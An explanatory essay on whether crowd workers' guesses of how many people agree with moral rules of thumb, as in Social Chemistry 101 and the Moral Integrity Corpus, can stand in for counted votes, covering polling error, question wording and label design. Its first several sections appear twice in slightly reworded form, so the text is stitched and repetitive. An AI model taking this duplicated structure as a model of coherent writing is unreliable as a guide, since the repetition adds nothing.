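# Annotators' guesses of moral agreement as a substitute for counted votes

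## Counting moral votes and guessing them

Researchers who want computers to handle everyday morality build large collections of moral rules, and they often want to record how many people agree with each one. The rules are usually written as *rules of thumb*, short sentences that each judge an action. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) write 292,000 of them for *Social Chemistry 101*, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

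A researcher can get a figure for agreement with the blender rule in two ways. The first is to ask 50 people whether they themselves think it is rude, and count the answers. If 41 say yes, the figure is 82%. The second is to ask one person what share of people would agree. If that person answers "about 80%", the two results look much the same in a spreadsheet.

Counting votes and guessing agreement measure different things. A person's *own judgement* is what that person thinks of the rule. The *vote share* is the proportion of a stated group who agree with the rule when each member gives their own judgement. *Estimated agreement* is a person's guess of the share of people who would agree. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am can still correctly guess that 90% of people would call it rude.

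Social Chemistry 101 contains estimated agreement under the name "anticipated agreement". *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a later dataset built from rules about chatbot replies, calls it "global consensus". Both labels record annotators' guesses about other people, but they are easy to mistake for votes. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), a paper on predicting disagreement between annotators, lists the anticipated-agreement labels among datasets that include annotators' "voting records". Labels like these remain guesses however many annotators answer. Forbes and colleagues gave 400 of their rules to 50 workers each, but still asked them to estimate other people's agreement.

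### Whose votes, on what question, and when

A vote share always belongs to a particular group, so "most people think gambling is wrong" is neither true nor false until the group is specified. Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries about nine behaviours in early 2025 (*Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad*, 2026). In Canada, 27% called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with 89% in Indonesia. Groups within one country can also differ widely. In the US, 59% of Protestants said homosexuality is morally wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics.

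Moral agreement also depends on when people are asked. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyan adults who called divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers a May 2026 poll of US adults, in which the acceptability of five out of 20 behaviours had dropped by six to nine percentage points in just one year.

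The answers a poll offers can greatly change the share of people who call something morally acceptable. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues* reports that 75% of US adults told Gallup in 2025 that divorce is morally acceptable. Gallup offers two answers, acceptable or wrong. In March of the same year, Pew Research Center (2026) offered US adults a third, "not a moral issue". Only 31% chose "morally acceptable", while 23% said divorce was wrong and 45% said it was not a moral issue. Public opinion presumably didn't change that much between the two polls. Pew's 31% and 45% add up to 76%, almost exactly Gallup's figure, so it looks as if many people who have no objection to divorce call it "acceptable" only when they can't answer that it isn't a moral issue. Switching from Gallup's wording to Pew's would cut the vote share for a rule that says divorce is acceptable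 by more than half, but leave the share for a rule that says it is wrong roughly the same.

There is decent evidence that mundane rules, such as one about kitchen appliances, vary less across groups than views on contested topics like divorce and gambling. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours are in 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library or eating on a bus. This gave 150 norms, with about 54 ratings per norm in each society. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, and a comparison with data from 2000 to 2003 showed only small changes. So for mundane rules, leaving the group and the date vague probably matters less than the gambling figures suggest.

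These data make it hard to estimate how much less. The participants were convenience samples with a mean age of 27, and more than half were students. The results are also mean ratings on a six-point scale, which don't determine a vote share. A mean in the middle of the scale could come from a society where everybody is lukewarm about eating on the bus, or from one where half the people find it fine and half find it disgusting.

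This also applies to guesses, because a guess estimates the vote share within some group, and that group has to be specified. The question in Social Chemistry 101 begins "What portion of people probably agree" and names no group. Forbes and colleagues said their study covered English-speaking cultures in North America. Three years later, *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) presented the same labels to a language model as guesses about "the world population". An annotator thinking of Canadians and a reader thinking of all humanity could differ by 40 points on a rule about gambling without either being wrong. Ziems and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by including "(globally)" in their question, though they asked workers in the United States.

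### The error in a counted share

Counting has its own error, because nobody asks the whole group. Suppose a fraction *p* of the group agrees with a rule, and a researcher asks *n* people picked at random. Code each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single answer then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the average of *n* independent answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the counted share and the true one:

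$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error is largest when the group splits evenly and shrinks as opinion becomes lopsided.

| Votes per rule | Standard error if *p* = 0.5 | Standard error if *p* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 4 points |

With one vote, the counted share can only be 0% or 100%, so for an evenly split rule it is always wrong by 50 points. With five votes, an evenly split group still produces a result of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in 12 out of 32 cases, which makes a maximally controversial rule look like one with a clear majority. With 50 votes, about 95% of counts fall within 14 points of the true share, which is enough to tell a controversial rule from a near-universal one but not 60% from 65%.

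Professional polls are more precise because they ask more people. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults for its May poll and gives a margin of ±4 points at the 95% level. The formula alone would give about ±3, but Gallup's margin also covers the effect of weighting the sample to match the population. If the 2025 poll had the same margin, the difference between the two years has a margin of nearly ±6 points, which the smallest one-year drop only just exceeds. These margins don't cover the effect of question wording, which Gallup lists as a separate source of error. In the divorce example, the choice of answer options changed the result by 44 points.

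Sampling error is manageable because a researcher can calculate it in advance and reduce it by collecting more votes. But a single guess may be within two points of the vote share or off by forty, and the researcher can't tell which from the guess alone.

### Why dataset builders ask for guesses anyway

Guessing is attractive mostly because it takes far fewer judgements than counting. Fifty votes on each of 292,000 rules would take 14.6 million judgements, while one guess per rule takes 292,000. Counting votes for this one attribute would have taken about three times as many answers as all of Social Chemistry 101, which holds a little over 4.5 million annotations across a dozen attributes per rule. Even five votes per rule would take 1.46 million judgements, and the resulting percentages would typically be off by about 20 points on the rules where people disagree most.

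Vote counts are limited by who votes as well as by money. Forbes and colleagues worked with 137 vetted workers, nearly all of them long resident in the United States. If those workers had supplied the 14.6 million votes, each would have judged about 107,000 rules, and the result would still have been the vote share among 137 people. To get the vote share of a country, let alone the world, a researcher has to recruit a sample of that population. Guesses seem to avoid this requirement, since an annotator in Ohio can guess what people in Indonesia think. The guess may be wrong, but on paper a researcher can use one cheap question to ask about groups that no dataset budget could poll.

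A guess can also express a degree of agreement, which a single vote can't. If a project can collect only one answer per rule, an annotator's yes or no is nearly useless for estimating how opinion splits, while the same annotator's guess of "about half" might be right. This seems to me the best argument for using guesses, but it compares one guess with one vote, and doesn't show that one guess is as good as fifty votes.

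## Counting moral votes and guessing them

Researchers who want computers to handle everyday morality build large collections of short moral rules, and they often want to record how many people agree with each one. The rules are usually written as *rules of thumb*, short sentences that each judge an action. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, had crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) write 292,000 of them, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

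A researcher can estimate how many people agree with the blender rule in two ways. One is to ask 50 people whether they themselves think the behavior is rude, and count the answers. If 41 say yes, the result is 82%. The other is to ask one person what share of people would agree, and that person might answer "about 80%". The two results look much the same in a spreadsheet.

Counted votes and guesses of agreement measure different things, so separate terms are useful. A person's *own judgement* is what that person thinks of a moral rule. The *vote share* is the proportion of a stated group who agree with the rule when each member gives their own judgement. *Estimated agreement* is a person's guess of the share of people who would agree. Someone who sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am every day can still correctly guess that 90% of people would call it rude.

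Social Chemistry 101 includes annotators' guesses of how many people would agree with each rule, under the name "anticipated agreement". In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected the same kind of guess for rules about chatbot replies and called it "global consensus". Neither label is a vote, but such guesses are easy to mistake for votes. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), a paper on disagreement between annotators, lists the anticipated-agreement labels among datasets with "voting records". *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses the same labels as the human answers for scoring language models, which is fair as long as the models are also guessing how many people would agree. Forbes and colleagues gave 400 of their rules to 50 workers each, but this didn't produce votes either, because the workers were still guessing how many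 other people would agree.

### Whose votes, on what question, and when

A vote share is always a share of a particular group, so "most people think gambling is wrong" is neither true nor false until the group is specified. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers surveys of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025. In Canada, 27% called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with 89% in Indonesia. Groups within a country can also differ widely. In the US, 59% of Protestants said homosexuality is morally wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics.

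Moral agreement also depends on the date. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyan adults who called divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Opinion can also shift within a year. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll of US adults in which the acceptability of five out of 20 behaviours had dropped by six to nine percentage points since the previous year.

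Wording can affect a vote count more than either. When Gallup asked US adults in 2025 to choose between "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", 75% called divorce acceptable, according to Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*. In March of the same year, Pew Research Center (2026) offered US adults a third answer, "not a moral issue", and only 31% picked "morally acceptable", while 23% said wrong and 45% said it was not a moral issue. Public opinion on divorce presumably didn't change that much between the two polls. The 31% and the 45% add up to 76%, almost exactly Gallup's figure, so it looks as if many people who have no objection to divorce will call it "acceptable" only when they can't answer "not a moral issue". Adding the third answer would cut support for a rule that says divorce is acceptable by more than half, but would barely change the vote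 share for a rule that says divorce is wrong.

There is decent evidence that mundane rules, such as one about kitchen appliances, hold more widely than judgements on contested topics like divorce and gambling. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports how appropriate 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 ordinary behaviours in 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library or eating on a bus. That makes 150 norms, with about 54 ratings per norm in each society. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, and a comparison with data from 2000 to 2003 found only small changes. So for mundane rules, leaving the group and the date vague probably causes less error than the gambling figures suggest.

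It is hard to say from these data how much less. The participants were convenience samples with a mean age of 27, and more than half were students. The results are mean ratings on a six-point scale, which don't determine a vote share. A mean in the middle of the scale could equally come from a society where everybody is lukewarm about eating on the bus or from one where half the people find it fine and half find it disgusting.

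A guess about moral agreement, like a count, depends on whose votes are meant. The question in Social Chemistry 101 begins "What portion of people probably agree" and names no group. Forbes and colleagues described their study as one of English-speaking cultures in North America. Three years later, *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) used a prompt that described the same labels to a language model as guesses about "the world population". An annotator thinking of Canadians and a reader thinking of humanity could differ by tens of percentage points on a rule about gambling without either being wrong. Ziems and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by including "(globally)" in their question, though the workers they asked were in the United States.

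### The error in a counted share

Counting has its own error, because nobody asks the whole group. Suppose a fraction *p* of the group agrees with a rule, and a researcher asks *n* random members. Code each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single answer then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the average of *n* independent answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the counted share and the true one:

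$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error is largest when the group splits evenly and shrinks as opinion becomes lopsided.

| Votes per rule | Standard error if *p* = 0.5 | Standard error if *p* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 4 points |

With one vote, the counted share can only be 0% or 100%, so it is off by 50 points for a rule that splits people evenly. Five votes are still too few, because an evenly split group will vote 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time (12 out of 32 cases), making a maximally controversial rule look like one with a clear majority. With 50 votes, about 95% of counts on such a rule fall within 14 points of the true share. That is enough to tell a controversial rule from a near-universal one, but not to tell 60% agreement from 65%.

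Professional polls do better by asking more people. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults for its May poll and gives a margin of error of ±4 points at the 95% level. The formula alone would give about ±3, but the published margin also covers the effect of weighting the sample to match the population. If the 2025 poll had the same margin, the difference between the two years has a margin of nearly ±6 points, and the smallest of the one-year drops is only just larger than that. These margins don't cover error from question wording, which Gallup lists separately. In the divorce example, the extra answer option coincided with a gap of 44 points.

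Sampling error is manageable because a researcher can calculate it in advance and reduce it by collecting more votes. But the researcher can't tell from a single guess whether it is within two points of the vote share or off by forty.

### Why dataset builders ask for guesses anyway

Guessing agreement is attractive mostly because it takes far fewer judgements than counting votes. Fifty votes on each of 292,000 rules would take 14.6 million judgements, while one guess per rule takes 292,000. Social Chemistry 101 holds a little over 4.5 million annotations, covering a dozen attributes per rule, so collecting fifty votes per rule for one attribute would have taken about three times as many answers as the entire dataset. Even five votes per rule would take 1.46 million judgements, and the resulting percentages would have a typical error of about 20 points on the rules where people disagree most.

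Counting votes takes a representative sample as well as money. Forbes and colleagues worked with 137 vetted workers. If those workers had supplied the 14.6 million votes, each would have judged about 107,000 rules, and the result would still have been the vote share among 137 people, nearly all of them long resident in the United States. To get the vote share of a country or the world, a researcher has to recruit a sample of that population. Guesses seem to avoid this requirement, since an annotator in Ohio can have an opinion about what people in Indonesia think. That opinion may be wrong, but in principle one cheap question can cover groups that no dataset budget could poll.

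A guess can also express a degree of agreement, which a single vote can't. If a project can collect only one answer per rule, one annotator's yes or no is nearly worthless as an estimate of how opinion splits, while the same annotator's guess of "about half" might be right. This is probably the best argument for using guesses, but it doesn't show that a guess is as good as fifty votes. Checking that would take fairly few judgements. Fifty votes on each of a thousand randomly chosen rules come to 50,000, about a sixth of the number needed to collect one guess for every rule.

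### Annotators can agree and still be wrong

The more common check is to give the same rule to several annotators and see how closely their labels match, which measures *reliability*. *Validity* is how closely a label matches what it is meant to measure, in this case the vote share. Suppose five annotators each guess that 90% of people would call the 5am blender rude, and a good poll then finds 60%. Their labels are perfectly reliable, but each is off by 30 points. Now suppose the five guesses are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The annotators hardly agree, but their average matches the poll. A dataset that kept only one of these guesses, picked at random, would have the wrong number four times out of five.

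When two people vote differently, neither has made an error, and the vote share records their disagreement. But if their guesses about the same group differ, at least one of them is wrong. Five annotators can all find the blender rude and still guess that anywhere from 50% to 95% of the group would agree, so a wide spread of guesses is not evidence that people are morally divided.

Psychologists have described two patterns that bear on the validity of annotators' guesses. In the *false consensus effect*, studied in experiments since the 1970s, people who hold a view tend to estimate its support higher than people who reject it do. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think.

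The two cause different errors. In an invented example of false consensus, 60% of the public finds the blender rude. People who find it rude guess 70% on average, and people who don't guess 45%. The average guess across the whole public is correct (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60). But a dataset with one annotator per rule will record a guess near 70% or near 45%, depending on who annotated the rule. And if the annotators are unrepresentative and 90% of them find the blender rude, the average guess rises to 67.5%, even though they are guessing about the same public.

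Pluralistic ignorance is worse in one respect, because a better sample of annotators doesn't fix it. If most people on a street don't mind blenders being used early in the morning, but have only heard from the one neighbour who does, most will guess that most of their neighbours object. Averaging everyone's guesses then gives a wrong answer that looks certain.

Whether guesses can replace counted votes therefore depends on how closely they follow real vote splits, particularly on rules that divide people, and on how far each guesser's own view shifts the guess.

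## How Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus recorded agreement

In both datasets, the agreement label is a worker's answer to one multiple-choice question on a long form. The answer's meaning depends a good deal on who filled in the form and what else they could express on it.

### From a 5am blender to a labelled rule

Forbes and colleagues started from 104,000 *situations*, one-sentence descriptions of everyday life. About 60% are titles of Reddit posts in which people confess something or ask whether they behaved badly, and the rest come from short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. One example from their slides on the project is "my roommate ran the blender at 5am".

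Each worker read a situation and wrote one to five rules inspired by it, as if explaining acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, and make sense to someone who had never seen the situation. The slides pair the blender with the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". *From Physical to Social Commonsense* (Forbes, 2021), the dissertation that includes the study, pairs it with a rule that favours the roommate, "You have the right to prepare food when you need to."

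Workers could write rules that support different judgments like this, but the guidelines told them not to submit a rule together with its plain inversion. That makes sense when the goal is variety, but it also removed a simple consistency check. If one worker guesses that 80% of people find early blending rude and another guesses that 60% find it perfectly polite, at least one of them is wrong, which is clear without a poll because the two shares add up to more than 100%.

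Next, a worker, usually not the one who had written the rule, filled in a form about it. For the blender rule, they would separate the action ("making loud noises while others are sleeping") from the judgement ("it's rude") and pick the person who should heed the rule, presumably the roommate. They then answered questions about morality, law, social pressure and agreement. Workers rejected about 2% of rules as confusing, vague or low quality, leaving 285,000 with labels.

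According to Forbes, 8,000 rules received five annotations each, in addition to the 400 that received fifty. Together these are about 3% of the labelled rules. For nearly all the others, the agreement label is one person's answer.

The 137 workers had passed a paid test that included a quiz on the guidelines, then a trial period in which the researchers read every rule they wrote. The researchers continued to spot-check both rules and annotations afterwards. This screening was careful by the standards of crowdsourcing, but the workers it selected weren't necessarily typical. Of these workers, 89% were white, 63% had no children, and only about a quarter lived in rural areas. A worker guessing what "people" think about noise at 5am will probably draw on the people they know.

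Many of the rules aren't moral, which complicates using the labels to measure moral agreement. Workers sorted the rules into overlapping categories, and put 58,000 under "it is what it is", which covers descriptions of how things are, and 100,000 under advice. The instructions' example of a description is "It is nice to be tall", while the advice includes taking the medicine a doctor prescribes. People can agree or disagree with rules like these, but a researcher interested in moral disagreement should filter them out first, and Forbes suggests filtering by category as an option for later work.

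### The question and its five answers

The agreement question reads "What portion of people probably agree that", followed by the rule. Workers chose one of five answers, and the appendix in which Forbes and colleagues describe the form gives an example statement for each:

| Share of people | Example statement | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| < 1% | Murdering people is great | Almost no one |
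| ~5–25% | There are ghosts | People occasionally think this |
| ~50% | Having an abortion is okay | Controversial |
| ~75–90% | Trying again after a failure is okay | Common belief |
| > 90% | Hurting your pets on purpose is bad | Universally true |

A second version of the question, with the same answer choices, is only about the action: what portion of people would agree that making loud noises while others are sleeping is bad?

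Neither version of the agreement question names a group, though other questions on the same form are more specific. Workers judged how legal an action is "where you live" and how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know)" feel about it. It's unclear whether the designers left the agreement question open on purpose.

Forbes and colleagues treated agreement as continuous in principle, and used ranges mainly to make the task less tiring. That is reasonable, since few people could say whether 70% or 75% of the public would agree with a given rule. But the ranges have gaps between them. A worker who believes that 60% of people agree has no correct answer to choose. The closest is "~50%", ten points away, while the bottom of "~75–90%" is fifteen points away. A worker who believes that 40% agree would also choose "~50%", so the label can't show which side has the majority on the rules where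 that is in doubt.

In Pew's figures for India, the share calling divorce wrong rose from 53% to 65%. Even an annotator who knew both figures and picked the nearest answer each time would record a jump from "controversial" to "common belief". If the share had risen only to 61%, the same annotator would record no change.

The descriptions beside the percentages create a different problem. "Universally true" describes whether a rule is true, not how popular it is, so a worker who is quite sure that hurting pets is wrong may pick it without having thought about how many people agree. "Controversial" is also ambiguous, because a rule that 70% of people accept can be very controversial if the other 30% are furious about it.

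The top answer is also reported inconsistently. It is over 90% in the appendix but over 99% in the diagram of the whole form in the slides by Forbes and colleagues. The released data don't resolve this, because they store the answers as codes from 0 to 4. Workers probably saw "over 99%", since it mirrors "< 1%" at the other end, and the Moral Integrity Corpus, which extended this scheme, also uses it. If so, a rule with 95% support has no correct answer either.

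The discrepancy matters because most of the labels are at that end of the scale. Of the 285,000 labelled rules, workers put about 1,000 under "almost no one", 5,000 under "people occasionally think this" and 36,000 under "controversial". The other 243,000 or so, or 85%, are in the top two answers. For most of the dataset, the label only separates common beliefs from universal ones, and the documents differ on where universal begins.

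The researchers had asked for basic rules of good behaviour, fit for a five-year-old, and such rules should be widely accepted, so the many high guesses aren't evidence that workers overestimate agreement. But they leave only about one rule in eight with the "controversial" label, and those are the rules for which a guess is most likely to differ from a vote.

### Where a worker could disagree

Workers also had to say how good or bad the action is, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Forbes and colleagues asked them to transcribe the judgement already in the rule rather than give their own. Since the scale lists "rude" under "bad", a worker labelling the blender rule should choose "bad" even if they think noise at 5am is fine.

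According to the appendix, workers who think the rule is wrong "can mark their disagreement through their annotation of the anticipated agreement attribute". Forbes and colleagues wanted to keep controversial opinions in the dataset as originally expressed and also mark them as controversial.

The agreement label can therefore record either a worker's estimate of what other people believe or the worker's own disagreement. Suppose a worker sees nothing rude in running a blender early in the morning but believes that 85% of people would call it rude. They would choose "common belief" if they answered the question as worded, but "controversial" or lower if they used the label to register their disagreement. Someone using the dataset can't tell which they did. The question about cultural pressure did ask for the worker's own feelings, but the answer doesn't show whether they agreed with the rule,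 because someone can feel strong pressure to be quiet and still think the rule is silly.

A worker who rejects a rule may mark that disagreement by answering below their estimate of public agreement, while a worker who accepts it just gives the estimate. Workers who reject a rule will therefore tend to report less agreement than those who accept it, even if they all have the same beliefs about the public. The false consensus effect would produce the same pattern, so if a researcher found it in these labels, part of it could come from that effect and part from workers following the instructions.

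It's hard to say how common this was. The question mentions only "people", not the worker, so someone who followed the wording would simply estimate how many people agree. The advice about marking disagreement is in the part of the form on the action's goodness, and may have affected the second agreement question more than the first. Most of the rules are bland, so workers can't have rejected many of them. I suspect the effect was small across the whole dataset and larger on the contested rules, where a worker is more likely to object.

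Asking workers one more question, "Do you agree with this rule?", would have removed the ambiguity by recording an actual vote next to each guess. It would have added one click to a form that already had a dozen attributes. Comparing the votes with the guesses across 285,000 rules would have shown how strongly workers' guesses depend on their own views.

### Multiplying judgement by agreement

Forbes and colleagues used the labels to plot the whole dataset. They coded judgement from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) and agreement from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (universal), then plotted the product of the two against cultural pressure. The product runs from −8, for actions that everyone agrees are very bad, to +8, for those that everyone agrees are very good. Illegal acts cluster where the product is very negative and people feel strong pressure not to act.

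If the worker in the blender example gives a plain estimate, the action gets −1 × 3 = −3. If they mark their disagreement by choosing "controversial", the action gets −1 × 2 = −2, which is closer to the neutral middle of the plot.

Multiplication seems a natural way to discount a judgement that few people share, but it implies something odd about the people who don't share it. Suppose a fraction *a* of people hold the judgement *j*, and the average judgement among everyone else is *m*. The average over the whole group is then

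$$aj + (1-a)m$$

The product *aj* equals this average only if *m* is zero, meaning that the people who disagree are neutral on average, which is sometimes clearly false. "Murdering people is great" has a judgement of +2 and an agreement code of 0, so its product is 0, the same as for an action that everyone considers neither good nor bad, even though nearly everyone who rejects that rule thinks murder is very bad.

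The product can also give the same value to a serious moral conflict and a settled minor rule. An action that half of people call very bad gets −2 × 2 = −4. Littering, which the instructions list as an example of "bad", also gets −1 × 4 = −4 if everyone agrees about it.

In a footnote, Forbes and colleagues concede that strict statisticians would call it "an abuse of notation" to plot ordered categories as numbers, let alone to multiply two of them, and explain that the plots are illustrations that don't support quantitative claims. The warning is correct because the categories aren't necessarily evenly spaced. In percentages, the step from "almost no one" to "occasionally" is roughly 15 points, while the step from "occasionally" to "controversial" is roughly 35. The same caution applies to averaging the codes or feeding them to a model as numbers, which is easy to do by accident when the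 data file contains only digits.

### Rules about chatbot replies

The Moral Integrity Corpus applies the scheme to conversations. Ziems and colleagues took questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, had three chatbots answer them, and kept the replies with moral content, which left 38,000 prompt-reply pairs. Three workers independently read each pair, and each wrote one rule that could help someone judge the reply. They could search the rules in Social Chemistry 101 to see what a good rule looks like.

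The Moral Integrity Corpus used 186 workers, who had to be in the United States and answer at least six of seven test questions correctly. Ziems and colleagues also asked about their politics and gave them a short questionnaire on moral values, which Forbes and colleagues hadn't done. A quarter of the workers leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. A researcher can therefore at least check whether liberal and conservative workers guessed different levels of agreement for similar rules.

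After writing a rule of thumb (RoT), the worker answered the question "What percent of people (globally) do you think agree with your RoT?" The options were "nobody" (< 1%), "rare" (5–25%), "controversial" (~50%), "most" (75–90%) and "all" (> 99%). This scale also has no option for a 60/40 split. Its names are better, though, because "most" and "all" describe numbers of people, whereas "universally true" describes the rule. The words "do you think" also make clear that the answer is a guess.

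Naming the group is another improvement, but it makes the guess much harder. A worker in the United States has to estimate the opinion of a population that is only about 4% American. For a rule against gambling, they would need to know that opinion in Indonesia is very different from opinion in Canada, and then weight each country by population. Many workers probably thought of people around them and perhaps adjusted somewhat for foreigners. This is difficult to check because nobody has polled the world on most of the Corpus's 99,000 distinct rules.

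The instructions included five worked examples, each with an agreement answer. The answer was over 99% for "It is wrong to kill your significant other", about 50% for "It is good to be involved in a community of faith", and 5–25% for "People should have the right to voluntarily end their own life". These answers are guesses too, and workers who studied them may have learned what answers the researchers expected for rules on religion or assisted suicide. If the examples are off, workers will have repeated some of the error on similar rules.

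### Rating a rule one has just written

The largest difference between the two procedures is that the person guessing agreement in Social Chemistry 101 usually hadn't written the rule, whereas in the Moral Integrity Corpus the rule's author made the guess. Three workers for each of the 38,000 pairs account for all 114,000 sets of annotations that Ziems and colleagues report, so the main agreement labels are workers' ratings of their own rules.

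In an invented example of this procedure using the blender rule, a user asks a chatbot, "What do you do that annoys your roommate?" and it replies, "I run the blender at 5am." One worker writes the rule "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping", a second writes one about sharing a kitchen, and a third writes that people may eat when they like. The first worker marks that the reply goes against their rule and guesses what percentage of the world agrees with the rule. They also rate how severe it is to break the rule, say 2 out of 5 ("unwise"), and pick the moral values involved. They then write a better reply for the chatbot, such as "I try to be quiet in the mornings."

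The heavy sleeper from the earlier example would probably never appear in the Moral Integrity Corpus, because someone who sees nothing wrong with the noise would have written a different rule and rated that one instead. This helps because annotators have little reason to use the agreement label to protest against their own rule, so dissent rarely gets mixed into the estimates. But it also means that nearly every guess about a rule comes from someone who believes in it. If the false consensus effect operates here, the guesses will all err toward too much agreement. In Social Chemistry 101, it would make guesses too high or too low depending on who got the rule.

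Having three workers per conversation doesn't correct this, since each rates a different rule. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that admits to smoking marijuana. Possible rules include "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs". Some people will accept both, but if the workers who wrote them each answered "most", at least half of the world would have to hold both views (two groups of 75% must overlap by at least 50%), which doesn't seem very plausible.

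The instructions did not require workers to believe the rules they wrote. A worker could write down a rule that other people hold, and in the assisted-suicide example, a rule received a low rating on the same form on which it first appears. But Ziems and colleagues say that any collection of moral judgements will reflect its annotators' worldviews, and most people asked to judge a reply will presumably write a rule they accept.

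In a secondary task, three new workers rated each rule without seeing the conversation. Ziems and colleagues used these ratings to measure reliability. These ratings are closer to what Social Chemistry 101 collected, and they are probably a better starting point than the rule author's rating for estimating how many people agree with a rule.

Quality control in the Corpus focused on the text of the rules. In a trial round of about 100 tasks, one of the researchers checked each worker's submissions in full and admitted the worker to the main stage after at least four correct submissions in a row. In the main stage, the inspector read only the rules. Ziems and colleagues argue that rules take the most effort, and that workers who wrote good ones generally gave reasonable answers in the other fields too. Automatic checks covered things like spelling and word count, but not agreement.

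This was a sensible use of limited time, since an inspector couldn't have known the right answer to the agreement question anyway. But a worker could have passed by writing thoughtful rules and then carelessly clicking "most" every time. Looking at each worker's distribution of answers would have caught the extreme cases without anyone needing to know the true shares.

### What the labels are for

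Forbes and colleagues describe the agreement label in two somewhat inconsistent ways. In the instructions on transcribing judgements, it flags controversial opinions. In the plot caption, it shows "how commonly held the belief is". If workers mix their own dissent with their estimate of public agreement, this does little harm to the first use, because a worker's rejection of a rule is evidence that people disagree about it. It is a problem for the second, because one person's objection can cause a widely held belief to be recorded as one that half the public rejects.

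Social Chemistry 101 also used the labels to steer a text generator, and a rough label may be enough for that. Given the blender situation and the label "controversial", the model should produce a rule like the one about the right to prepare food. A user who asks for a debatable rule needs to get one, but doesn't much care whether 45% or 60% of people support it.

Ziems and colleagues say more about purpose, partly in response to critics of Delphi, a 2021 model that learned from Social Chemistry 101 and other datasets to pronounce actions right or wrong. The critics had objected that Delphi gave one system's judgements a kind of global authority. Ziems and colleagues answer that their rules aren't universally binding, and that they "explicitly model the subjectivity of the domain" with the agreement and severity labels. They intend the rules to describe the moral assumptions that a chatbot's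 reply might contain, so that people can inspect those assumptions. They also require users to sign a data use agreement, and warn against taking the output of models trained on the Corpus as moral advice.

Noting how many people might agree with each rule is a good answer to the charge of claiming moral authority. A dataset that contains both "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs", each with such a note, doesn't present either view as the correct one. But a single percentage is a limited model of subjectivity. It can't show who disagrees or why, and a rule that divides every country evenly gets the same "~50%" as one that half the world's countries accept and the other half reject. The workers' political leanings help a little, but they describe the person who guessed rather than the people the guess is about.

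Disclaiming moral authority also does not make the label more accurate. The worked example on assisted suicide implies that no more than about a quarter of the world thinks people have the right to end their lives. A good enough poll could show that to be false, even though the example takes no position on whether people have that right.

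## Repeated annotation of the same rules

About 3% of the rules in Social Chemistry 101 were each labelled by several workers, so their guesses can be compared with each other. If guesses about the same rule differ widely, a single worker's label is a poor estimate of the vote share, whatever that share is.

### Fifty guesses per rule

The 400 rules with fifty labels each were drawn equally from four sources: Reddit's confessions forum, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the short stories and Dear Abby. They include "It's wrong to sleep around", "It is good to be patient" and "It's good to work at home". The 20,000 labels came from 100 workers, so the average worker labelled half of the rules.

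Forbes and colleagues found in an appendix regression that a worker's gender, education, urban residence and home state's politics each shifted the guess slightly. Individuals within a group can still differ widely. Men and women might both guess 75% on average for the blender rule, while individuals of either sex guess anything from 50% to 95%. Knowing that a label came from a woman in a city would therefore do little to correct it. The public file also leaves out these details, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had to request them from the dataset's creators.

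The same paper summarises how well the fifty workers matched using *Krippendorff's alpha*, a common measure of reliability. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same rule, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels, regardless of rule. If workers always agree, alpha is 1. If two labels on the same rule are no closer than two labels on different rules, alpha is about 0.

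In an invented example, three workers label the blender rule 3, 3 and 4 on the scale from 0 ("almost no one") to 4 ("universal"), and three label a rule about abortion 2, 2 and 3. The disagreement between two labels is their squared difference. Within each rule, two of the three pairs differ by one step, so *D*ₒ is 2/3. Across all 15 pairs among the six labels, the average squared difference is 17/15. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/3)/(17/15), or 0.41.

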